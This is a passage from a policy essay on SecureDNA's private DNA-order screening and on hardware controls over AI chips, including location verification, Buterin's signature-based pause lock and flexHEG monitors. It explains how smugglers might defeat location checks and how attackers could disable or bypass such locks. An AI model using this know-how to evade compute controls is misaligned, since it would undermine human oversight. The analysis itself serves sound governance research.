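6. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", together with a signed and dated record of how many windows it checked and against which version of the list. A supplier can keep this as proof that it screened the order.

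Hashing alone would hide very little. There are only about 10^18 possible 30-letter windows, and most orders contain known genes, so a snoop could hash likely candidates and look for matches. With a secret key, every guess requires a request to the key servers, which limit how many they answer.

To blind h, the hash of one window, the supplier's software picks a random number b and sends the key servers h^b, from which nobody can recover h. The servers raise this to the power of the secret key k and return h^(bk). The software then raises the reply to the power 1/b, which cancels b and leaves h^k, the keyed hash. This way the supplier never reveals h or learns k. The calculations use a number system in which raising to a power is easy but, as far as anyone knows, finding the power from the result is infeasible.

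No single server holds k. The designers treat k as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each server one other point on the curve. With a threshold of three, the curve is a parabola. Any three points determine it, but two points are compatible with every possible value of k. The servers never pool their points. Each raises the blinded number to a power calculated from its own point, and when the supplier's software multiplies the replies, the powers add up to k. With five servers, two can be offline without stopping the system. The servers also replace their points regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

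| Who | What they learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The customer's order, and whether any of it matches a hazard | The secret key and the rest of the hazard list |
| Operators of the key servers | How many windows each supplier submits | The order, the hazard list and the result |
| Operator of the database | How many windows there are, which hashed entries they match, and possibly whether two orders overlap | The sequence, and the hazards behind the hashes |

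As the table shows, the system hides orders from outsiders but not from the supplier, who has to read the sequence to make it. The privacy gain is greater with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, because then nobody outside the laboratory sees the sequence.

The hazard list covers toxins and pathogens under American, European and Chinese export controls, viruses that scientists have said could cause a pandemic, and every virus known to make people ill. The developers remove any window that also occurs in harmless organisms, and for some hazards they add variants they predict would still work. In principle, scientists could add a newly discovered threat without anyone else finding out what it was. In 2024, however, every entry was a publicly known hazard, and SecureDNA's staff maintained the list. A hidden list would be harder to govern because customers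 could not check that it contained only hazards.

Some laboratories need dangerous DNA for good reasons. When they order it, they can attach an exemption token, which is a signed list of the hazards they may work with. The foundation certifies national biosafety authorities, which certify local biosafety officers, who approve each laboratory's list. A team developing a poultry vaccine, for example, could ask for an exemption that covers dangerous strains of bird flu. Its members could then order that DNA, but only for delivery to the laboratory's registered address. They would also have to prove their identity with a one-time code or a hardware key that costs $20 to $30. Each such order triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. These laboratories give up some privacy, because the database receives the token and the list of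 hazards in it.

### What the tests measured

In 2024 the developers ran SecureDNA on anonymised orders for more than 150,000 genes and short fragments that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The orders totalled about 67 million base pairs, or letters of DNA, with 61 million for biological research and 6 million for storing computer data.

About 96% of the sequences matched nothing. Another 2.6% matched only entries that the developers had marked as harmless and kept for analysis, and 0.45% matched common laboratory sequences that originally came from a virus or a regulated organism. About 0.9% had a match that counted (the paper gives both 0.86% and 0.91%). The system would have denied 0.41% of all sequences, or roughly 600, and allowed the rest, in some cases with an alert to the supplier.

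Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms. They investigated each match and found that every denied sequence was closely related to the hazard it matched. None of the data-storage orders matched a virus, which is the clearest evidence, because those sequences encode files and could match one only by chance.

This definition of "false alarm" is narrow. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nearly all of those 600 denials would presumably have affected legitimate researchers. Almost two-fifths were for viruses that were only close relatives of a regulated or potential pandemic virus. Most of these relatives do cause disease, and a laboratory that works with them should already have permission from a biosafety authority. The developers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first denial. How much this would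 hinder research depends on how quickly biosafety officers issue exemptions, which the test did not examine.

It also did not measure how many hazards the system misses. The best evidence on that comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which sent blinded sets of sequences to the makers of several screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. SecureDNA staff co-wrote the paper. The sequences were 200 letters long, and shorter ones are harder to judge.

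NIST has also tested suppliers every month since August 2025, using 200 dangerous sequences, 200 harmless ones and 600 that it does not grade. By July 2026 the median sensitivity was 96.75%, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, so the typical supplier missed six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences. The passing standard is much stricter about missed hazards than about false alarms, which cause trouble for innocent customers. A supplier needs a sensitivity above 95% but an accuracy of only 75%, so one that caught every dangerous sequence could pass while wrongly flagging nearly half of the harmless ones.

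In a further test, NIST placed twelve real orders with several suppliers for DNA that included fragments of the smallpox virus. Suppliers followed up in some way on nine of the orders before supplying the DNA, but not on the other three. In some of those three cases, the supplier may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so the result is hard to interpret.

### What screening costs

SecureDNA's prototype used about $8,000 of computing a year and could screen 10 billion base pairs in that time. At full capacity, screening a gene of 1,000 base pairs would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Baum and colleagues estimate that a one-time purchase of $50,000 in hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years. Suppliers also need their own computers, but even a very large supplier would need only three desktop machines at $2,000 each, and a $50 minicomputer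 is enough for a benchtop synthesizer.

Human review costs far more. Diggans and Leproust, who worked for the large DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that interpreting the matches generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics, and that many matches were false alarms. The cost of screening was also fairly fixed, so it became a larger part of the price as DNA got cheaper. Gammack, who writes from inside the industry, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

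But checking sequences is now cheap. The Sentinel staff say that no supplier in 2026 can credibly call it too expensive. The main cost is checking customers, because someone has to look into their employers, publications and any sanctions against them. The strategy cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. Checking regular customers would cost much less per order, particularly if suppliers accepted each other's checks.

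A mandate also has costs beyond the price of software. The Sentinel staff cite British research which found that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of around £60 million a year in one fairly small market. The benefits are much less certain than the costs, since they depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one.

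### Weaknesses in the design

Software that uses good cryptography can still have weaknesses elsewhere. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS in February 2026, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues worked out from the source code how the parts of SecureDNA identify themselves to one another. They did not break the cryptography, and they judged the secrecy of customers' orders to be solidly protected, but they found problems in other parts of the system.

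One flaw was that suppliers could confirm the identity of a key server or the database, but neither the server nor the database could confirm the identity of a supplier. An attacker who controlled one server could pose as an honest supplier and use that supplier's allowance of queries to probe the hazard list. The researchers built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low. The attacker would first have to take over a server or trick suppliers into connecting to a false one, the extra traffic would probably attract attention, and most of the hazards are already public knowledge. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes the flaw with a protocol that the researchers designed and formally verified, a change of about five lines of code.

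They also found that the database's replies contained nothing tying them to particular queries. Under some conditions, an attacker could have swapped two replies so that a dangerous order received the answer to a harmless one. Those conditions cannot arise in the present software. Version 1.1.0 adds an optional mode in which the database signs its reply together with a hash of the query. That could solve the problem, but Sherman and colleagues had not studied it.

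In response to these findings, the SecureDNA team said that its main defence against misuse of the system was monitoring, by staff and by unpublished software. Sherman and colleagues warn that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years. The $8,000 bill covers computers but not the monitoring staff. The foundation also issues all the certificates the system relies on, and in the 2024 prototype it ran the key servers itself. Splitting a key among servers protects well against a hacker, but does little to protect against an organisation that runs all of them. Customers still have to trust the foundation to some extent, though with much less information than an ordinary inspector would have.

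### The American policy of November 2026

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. From 2024 the government planned to make researchers with federal grants buy only from suppliers that screened, but it let suppliers vouch for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks.)

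Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (letters) or more with a NIST-verified tool. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will define the sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and will test tools and suppliers by trying to get past them. A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that a verified tool has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST approves.

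A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud on public funds.

The policy comes into force in stages and takes full effect in October 2027. Changing the framework seems to have caused some delay. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the 2024 version would have lowered its threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026. The new version arrived 15 months after President Trump's deadline, but it adds independent testing and real penalties.

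It also chose less privacy than the technology allows. NTI says that verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If flagged orders are as legitimate as those in SecureDNA's test appear to have been, most of these reports will be about researchers entitled to the DNA they ordered. Baum and colleagues had proposed a more private record, in which suppliers keep only hashed orders and trusted parties release the keys after a catastrophe. That would help the police trace an attacker without giving them records on everyone else, but it would not help them stop an attack in preparation.

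The largest gap is that NSTM-6 does not bind companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal funds. About 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Many suppliers serve both federally and privately funded customers and may screen everyone, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on its budget.

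Two bipartisan bills could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the rule would cover every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, into one law that covers all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. Unusually, much of the industry supports a universal rule, because it would stop less careful firms from undercutting the rest.

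### Europe, Britain and the problem of coverage

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, goes further than NSTM-6. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever pays for the research. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Early in 2026, Mehta and Hopkins expected the act to be adopted in 2027 (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The United Kingdom has had detailed but voluntary guidance since October 2024. By June 2026 the British government had named mandatory screening as a priority but had not yet required it.

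Gaps between countries matter because an attacker needs only one willing supplier. Members of the main industry consortium already screen an estimated 80% of the DNA made in the world. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had screening that outsiders could identify. China has about a third of the world's suppliers and no national screening rule, although some of its largest firms belong to the consortium.

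The Sentinel staff do not think every supplier has to screen orders. They worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model of an attacker who chooses a supplier, may be refused or reported, and may try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit rose quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%. The staff therefore aim to cover more than 80% of suppliers by 2030. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for stolen cars, which reduced theft sharply in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison fits poorly with their own model, in which 2% coverage would achieve nothing. LoJack also led the police to the thief, whereas a refused order does so only if the supplier reports it and someone investigates.

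Their argument also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so they oppose public lists of those that do. NSTM-6 makes this secrecy difficult, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified, and anyone with that information can work out which are not. A law covering the whole market would remove most of this problem within the United States, which is a stronger reason for the bills than fairness between competitors.

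Rules in large markets also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign firms have to meet American conditions to sell to customers with federal grants, and the Sentinel staff know of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends putting screening on the agenda of talks with Beijing because neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

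### Whether the machinery can be reused

A DNA check cannot stop a weapon that needs no DNA, but Sentinel argues that building the check teaches governments and companies how to build others. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call screening one of the most mature safeguards in biosecurity. They expect it to produce lessons in how to verify customers, set international standards, make tools that companies want to use, and improve the wording of policies before they become regulation. They admit that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and say they would change their plans if it did. In that case, these lessons might be most of what the effort had achieved.

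Some of the methods for checking DNA suppliers and their customers should also work well for other products and services. The Sentinel strategy points out that suppliers could in theory check their customers for any product. A researcher who has proved their identity and purpose once could use the same credential to buy a live virus or book time in an automated laboratory. Sentinel is supporting work on a credential that both DNA suppliers and AI companies would accept. Auditors who know how to test a DNA supplier could probably learn to test other businesses.

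Sequence matching, however, is unique to DNA. SecureDNA's method works because experts can write a hazard down as a set of exact strings and search an order for them. Monrad and colleagues want to secure contract research firms, automated laboratories, plasmids (small loops of DNA) and live pathogens next. A client of a contract research firm describes an experiment, and no list of strings would capture every dangerous one. A seller of live pathogens already knows what is in the vial and only needs to find out who is buying it. Both cases depend almost entirely on the customer check, which is the more expensive and intrusive half of the system. Later controls that rely mainly on this check would probably cost more per transaction than DNA screening and protect privacy less.

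Legal authority does not carry over to other technologies either. NSTM-6 applies to DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, so a new product would need a new rule. The United States took 15 months longer than planned to revise its policy on a technology that officials had been discussing for two decades, which suggests that law and politics cause much of the delay. S. 3741 might help a little, since it would create a place at NIST for testing new biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in the government's powers. Nobody has yet adapted the DNA controls to another technology and measured the time or money saved, and Sentinel, which funds much of this work, has an interest in believing the savings will be large.

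Reuse could also make the checks broader. Monrad and colleagues want to combine signs of misuse from several parts of the biological supply chain and pass them to law enforcement. This could catch an attacker who looks harmless to each supplier alone. But it would link a laboratory's DNA orders to its other purchases and contracts, and the combined record would reveal much more about its research than any one check does. SecureDNA's privacy guarantees apply to a single comparison between an order and a list. A pooled system would need its own guarantees and a decision about who may search it.

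## The case for tracking AI chips and preparing an emergency slowdown

AI companies train and run their most advanced systems on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in large data centres. Officials can check on a chip repeatedly because it keeps working for years, usually on a network. A DNA supplier, by contrast, has to judge an order before shipping it, because nobody can easily check on the DNA afterwards. Some people who worry about AI want governments to record where the chips are and build a way to switch most of them off, but to use the switch-off only if AI systems begin to look dangerous. Others want governments to use the same tools permanently.

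### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to central authorities. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) quotes Bostrom's description of the "freedom tag" as an example of extreme central control, and warns that the centre is often itself the source of the risk. But he found one criticism from AI safety researchers compelling. If superintelligence might be only about six years away, defences could take too long to build, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. He therefore set out the regulation he would support in that case, including a global off switch.

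He was wary of most rules. California's SB 1047 depended on the cost of training a model, which was already falling. He also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety laws.

His first choice was liability, which lets people sue for the harm that AI causes. He would put it as close to the user as possible, since the user decides what the AI does. Making developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable gives them more reason to keep their models secret and monitor their customers. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for these companies. A less familiar proposal would make the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. Buterin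 concedes that liability does little about militaries. It is also weak against the largest disasters, because a company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether the damage is ten billion dollars or a trillion.

Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause" if he became convinced that liability was not enough. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one to two years. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he gives no basis for the number. He also argues that AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, so such a cut could decide whether people managed to stop a runaway system.

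The simple version relies on registering hardware and verifying its location. Officials would know where the chips were, but they would still have to order each owner to switch them off, and they could excuse whomever they liked. Buterin's more advanced version puts the switch in the hardware:

1. Manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a small trusted chip that can recognise the digital signatures of three major international bodies. At least one of the three has no military ties.
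2. Each week, every body that is content for AI work to continue signs a message saying so. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it.
3. The trusted chip lets the hardware run for another week if it receives all three signatures.
4. If even one body declines to sign, the hardware stops when the week runs out.

The message does not name a device, so a signature that works on one machine works on all of them. A government could not pause its rivals' machines while keeping its own military's running, because anyone could copy the military's signature. To prevent private deals, the trusted chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Buterin thinks this makes the switch much harder to use selectively than a legal order, which can gain exceptions over time. He adds that having to go online every week would be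 annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

This applies only to hardware that contains the lock. A military could order chips without one, and Buterin relies on random inspections to catch that. Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto, so a government that gained control of one body could stop industrial AI work everywhere. Requiring only two would remove the veto but let two bodies overrule the third. Buterin does not name the bodies, and governments would probably care more about who they are than about the cryptography.

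The lock would also take years to become useful. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has a lock, and nobody retires or modifies the old ones. Half of all computing power would still be unlocked after one year, and a quarter after two. A pause could remove 90% of computing power only after about 3.3 years, and 99% only after about 6.6. If superintelligence is six years away, a government that wants to be able to remove 99% by then is already late. This is a stronger argument for building the switch early than any Buterin makes. He mainly says that an unused switch would do developers little harm.

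### Lasting denial and an indefinite halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes permanent rather than emergency measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, as governments try to do with weapons of mass destruction. Compute security would track advanced chips and keep them from smugglers. Information security would stop thieves from copying the trained parameters of powerful models. Safeguards in the AI systems would make them refuse requests such as helping a customer build a biological weapon. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, notes that the proposals on chips have attracted less attention than the paper's ideas on deterrence, and asks whether other countries could accept the United States having the power to disable their hardware.

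This plan requires a way to disable individual chips, which Buterin tried to rule out. If a chip disappeared from Singapore and turned up in a hostile country, its maker or a government would want to disable only that chip. Each chip would need its own permission, and whoever issued the permissions could also refuse them to a political opponent or a commercial rival. But because chips could be disabled individually, most users would never lose their computing power. Buterin objects that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and would prefer limits that apply equally to everyone.

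The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and the infrastructure to enforce it. Its researchers argue that better verification would let more harmless work continue, since without it, as Barnett warned, states might have to switch everything off. Buterin's lock would switch off all industrial hardware, because it cannot tell one use from another. That makes his scheme harder to abuse, but using it would also do more economic damage.

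Verification may become harder as AI changes. Buterin observed that in newer models, such as OpenAI's o1, costs were shifting from training to inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer a question. If more computing power during inference makes a model much more capable, running an old model may not be harmless. Inspectors would then have to know how much computing each user had and perhaps what it was for, and this information would reveal more than a report that no training is taking place.

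MIRI also claims that controls on large clusters of chips need not affect ordinary people. That depends on the threshold. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Such a cluster costs roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but not households. The threshold may also have to fall. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. The campaigners at If Anyone Builds It allow ten years for this. On either estimate, MIRI's claim would hold for years rather than decades, but the halt it wants has no fixed end.

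### Finding out where a chip is

All three plans start with a registry that lists each advanced chip, its owner and the site where it should be. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and later owners would report any sale or move. A registry that relies only on these reports quickly becomes inaccurate, especially if an owner has a reason to lie, so it needs a way to check that each chip is at its listed site.

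The leading method times a signal's round trip. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, which puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight route, so a chip connected by fibre has to be well within 1,500 kilometres to reply in time.

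The proof of identity stops a smuggler from leaving another machine near the server to answer for the missing chip. The server can send a fresh random number each time, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. A smuggler could set up a relay in Malaysia that forwards the number to a chip in China, but the detour would delay the reply. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip.

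A slow reply could come from a distant chip or a congested network, so officials need a second method to follow up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests using signal delay for routine checks and sending inspectors, or asking for a live video tour, when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage the scene or fake it with AI. Signal delay also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not switched on.

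IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and recommends combining it with a central registry. It estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is tiny compared with the value of the chips, though it presumably excludes the cost of inspectors to investigate suspicious results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two methods it considered best, signal checks and physical inspections. It found signal checks more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections.

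Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which chips regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. This does not show where the chips are, but a thief would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice. The method could suit a customer who objects to reporting a location to a foreign company.

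### What works in 2026

Location checks have moved from proposal to commercial use in about a year. Researchers had already demonstrated the delay method on H100 chips when Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. This software helps data centres monitor their chips and can also show where they are. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with three generations of chips, but that only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support cryptographic proof that their components are genuine.

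The software was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November, it announced that all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to install the software. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

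By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is fewer than the estimated 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia had not published a timetable, penalties for refusing, or how it would confirm locations during an audit. The resulting registry is partial and privately held, and it cannot be used to switch chips off.

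Congress may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism", which could be a signal check, a site inspection or something else. Companies would also have to report credible signs that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* calls the bill light regulation. The bill does not require tracking technology or remote shut-off, and the Commerce Department can waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

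That flexibility could make the act weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace whatever would reveal a violation. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also thinks a year is too long to wait. Whether the act produces a reliable record will depend mostly on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

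The industry's main public objection, that tracking may not be feasible, is now much weaker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to make its own tracking compulsory, which is better evidence that he was right.

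As of early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill would also include two related bills on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute the new momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a customer that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure a year earlier, so the change owes more to politics than to better technology.

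Even if it passes, the act will supply only part of what a pause would need. It covers chips that leave the United States, but not those in data centres inside the country. It also addresses only a chip's location, and a customer in another country can rent the chip's computing power over the internet, which the Commerce Department covered in a separate rule in November 2026. The act also wouldn't let anyone stop a chip from running. Foster plans to propose that power in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). His bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify the licence before connecting. If each licence belonged to one processor, this would be closer to the selective control that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want than to Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures.

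### Hardware that can enforce a rule

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious device that would check what a chip is doing and block work that breaks an agreed rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, introduce the idea in a study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. It has three main parts:

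- A *guarantee processor* sits alongside the AI chip, monitors its work and compares it with the rules.
- An *interlock* controls the path by which data enters and leaves the chip, so the guarantee processor can cut the chip off.
- A *secure enclosure* surrounds both and is designed to detect or resist anyone who tries to open it.

The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could change them without making new chips. One rule could limit how many chips can work together. Each chip would encrypt its messages so that only members of an approved group could read them, and a large training run would need approval for a large group. Another rule might cap the total computing that goes into one model. The device could report only that a chip had followed the rules, without showing an inspector the model or the data. This is structured transparency applied to AI computing, and it would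 give MIRI the verification it needs to let harmless work continue.

FlexHEGs are much less mature than location checks. The 2025 study sets out designs and open problems for engineers and funders, whereas Fleet Intelligence already runs on data-centre chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the device into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and changing only firmware or software. Building it in should give the strongest protection, but would again mean a long wait while locked chips replace unlocked ones. Software could reach old chips in weeks, but the people it is meant to restrain often control the machines it runs on. A government that wanted protection soon would probably have to start with the weaker version and replace it later.

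### Whether a brake invites rivals to defect

If one country slows down, another can use the time to overtake it. Buterin himself makes a version of this objection to slowing technology in general. He writes that whoever finds the most deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead, and that policies to slow technology can work for a while but not forever. When a reader called his proposed pause naive without military enforcement, he agreed that it would be daunting but said the same of nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI (Coinlive).

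The arithmetic strengthens this objection. If a country with 5% of the world's AI computing stays out of the scheme and the pause removes 90% of the world total, that country has half of what still runs. A 99% pause is possible only if all the holdouts together have less than 1%. Buterin's target therefore requires the United States, China and any other country with large data centres to take part from the start. His remark that the pause need not force small countries to join is true only as long as those countries have little computing power.

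Merely building the brake gives a rival much less chance to get ahead, because nobody slows down until the three bodies stop signing. But governments would have to trust the brake before they bought hardware that contained it. In 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to show that its H20 chips had no hidden access, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. If suspicion alone can cause that much trouble, an openly declared American off switch would be a strong reason to buy Chinese chips instead, and each lost sale would weaken the control. Buterin's equal treatment of all countries helps, provided that China has a real say in choosing the bodies and builds the brake into its own chips.

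A rival that joined the pause could still cheat by hiding unlocked chips. Registries, location checks and random inspections make it harder to conceal a cluster large enough to matter, and a pause of only one or two years gives a cheat little time to profit. But the records have to exist before the pause begins, because nobody can later account for chips that were never recorded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on promises, as they expect major powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country dominance. This needs no treaty, but a mistaken attack on a rival's data centre could start the kind of conflict that a slowdown is meant to avoid.

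### Whether locks create new security holes

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against both hidden access and kill switches in 2025, writing that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, only dangerous vulnerabilities. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires neither. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause from the 2025 version that rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's function. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think engineers can add location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

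They are probably right about location checks. Such a check only has to report where a chip is, so an attacker who defeated it might hide a chip or learn where one was, but could not stop it from working. Reber's warning applies much better to Buterin's lock and to flexHEGs, which are designed to stop chips from working. A flaw in the lock could let criminals disable a hospital's computers, or let a government's opponents disable its data centres during a war.

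Buterin's design deals with some of these dangers. The lock is public and anyone can inspect how it works, so it isn't a secret backdoor. An attacker who wanted to keep chips running during a pause would have to steal the key of every body that had stopped signing, though that might be only one. Cutting a data centre's internet connection would not necessarily shut it down. Three ordinary digital signatures take up about 200 bytes, so if the lock did not also require a blockchain proof, an operator could receive them by telephone and type them in.

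An attacker could find it easier to stop the chips than to keep them running, because stopping them would not require stealing a key. Disabling one of the bodies for a week, or destroying its key, would be enough. Backup keys would reduce that risk but give thieves more keys to steal. The bodies could also let each signature last for a month, which would leave time to recover from an attack, but an emergency stop could then take a month to work.

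The lock also depends on whoever makes it. A factory could secretly leave out the trusted chip or add a flaw that only its own government knew about. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single method of checking hardware for such tampering is enough. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral bodies so that rival countries can trust the results. A worldwide lock would need the strictest layer on nearly every industrial AI chip, so it would be a much larger undertaking than the location checks already in use.

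## The case for adapting to spread instead of preventing it

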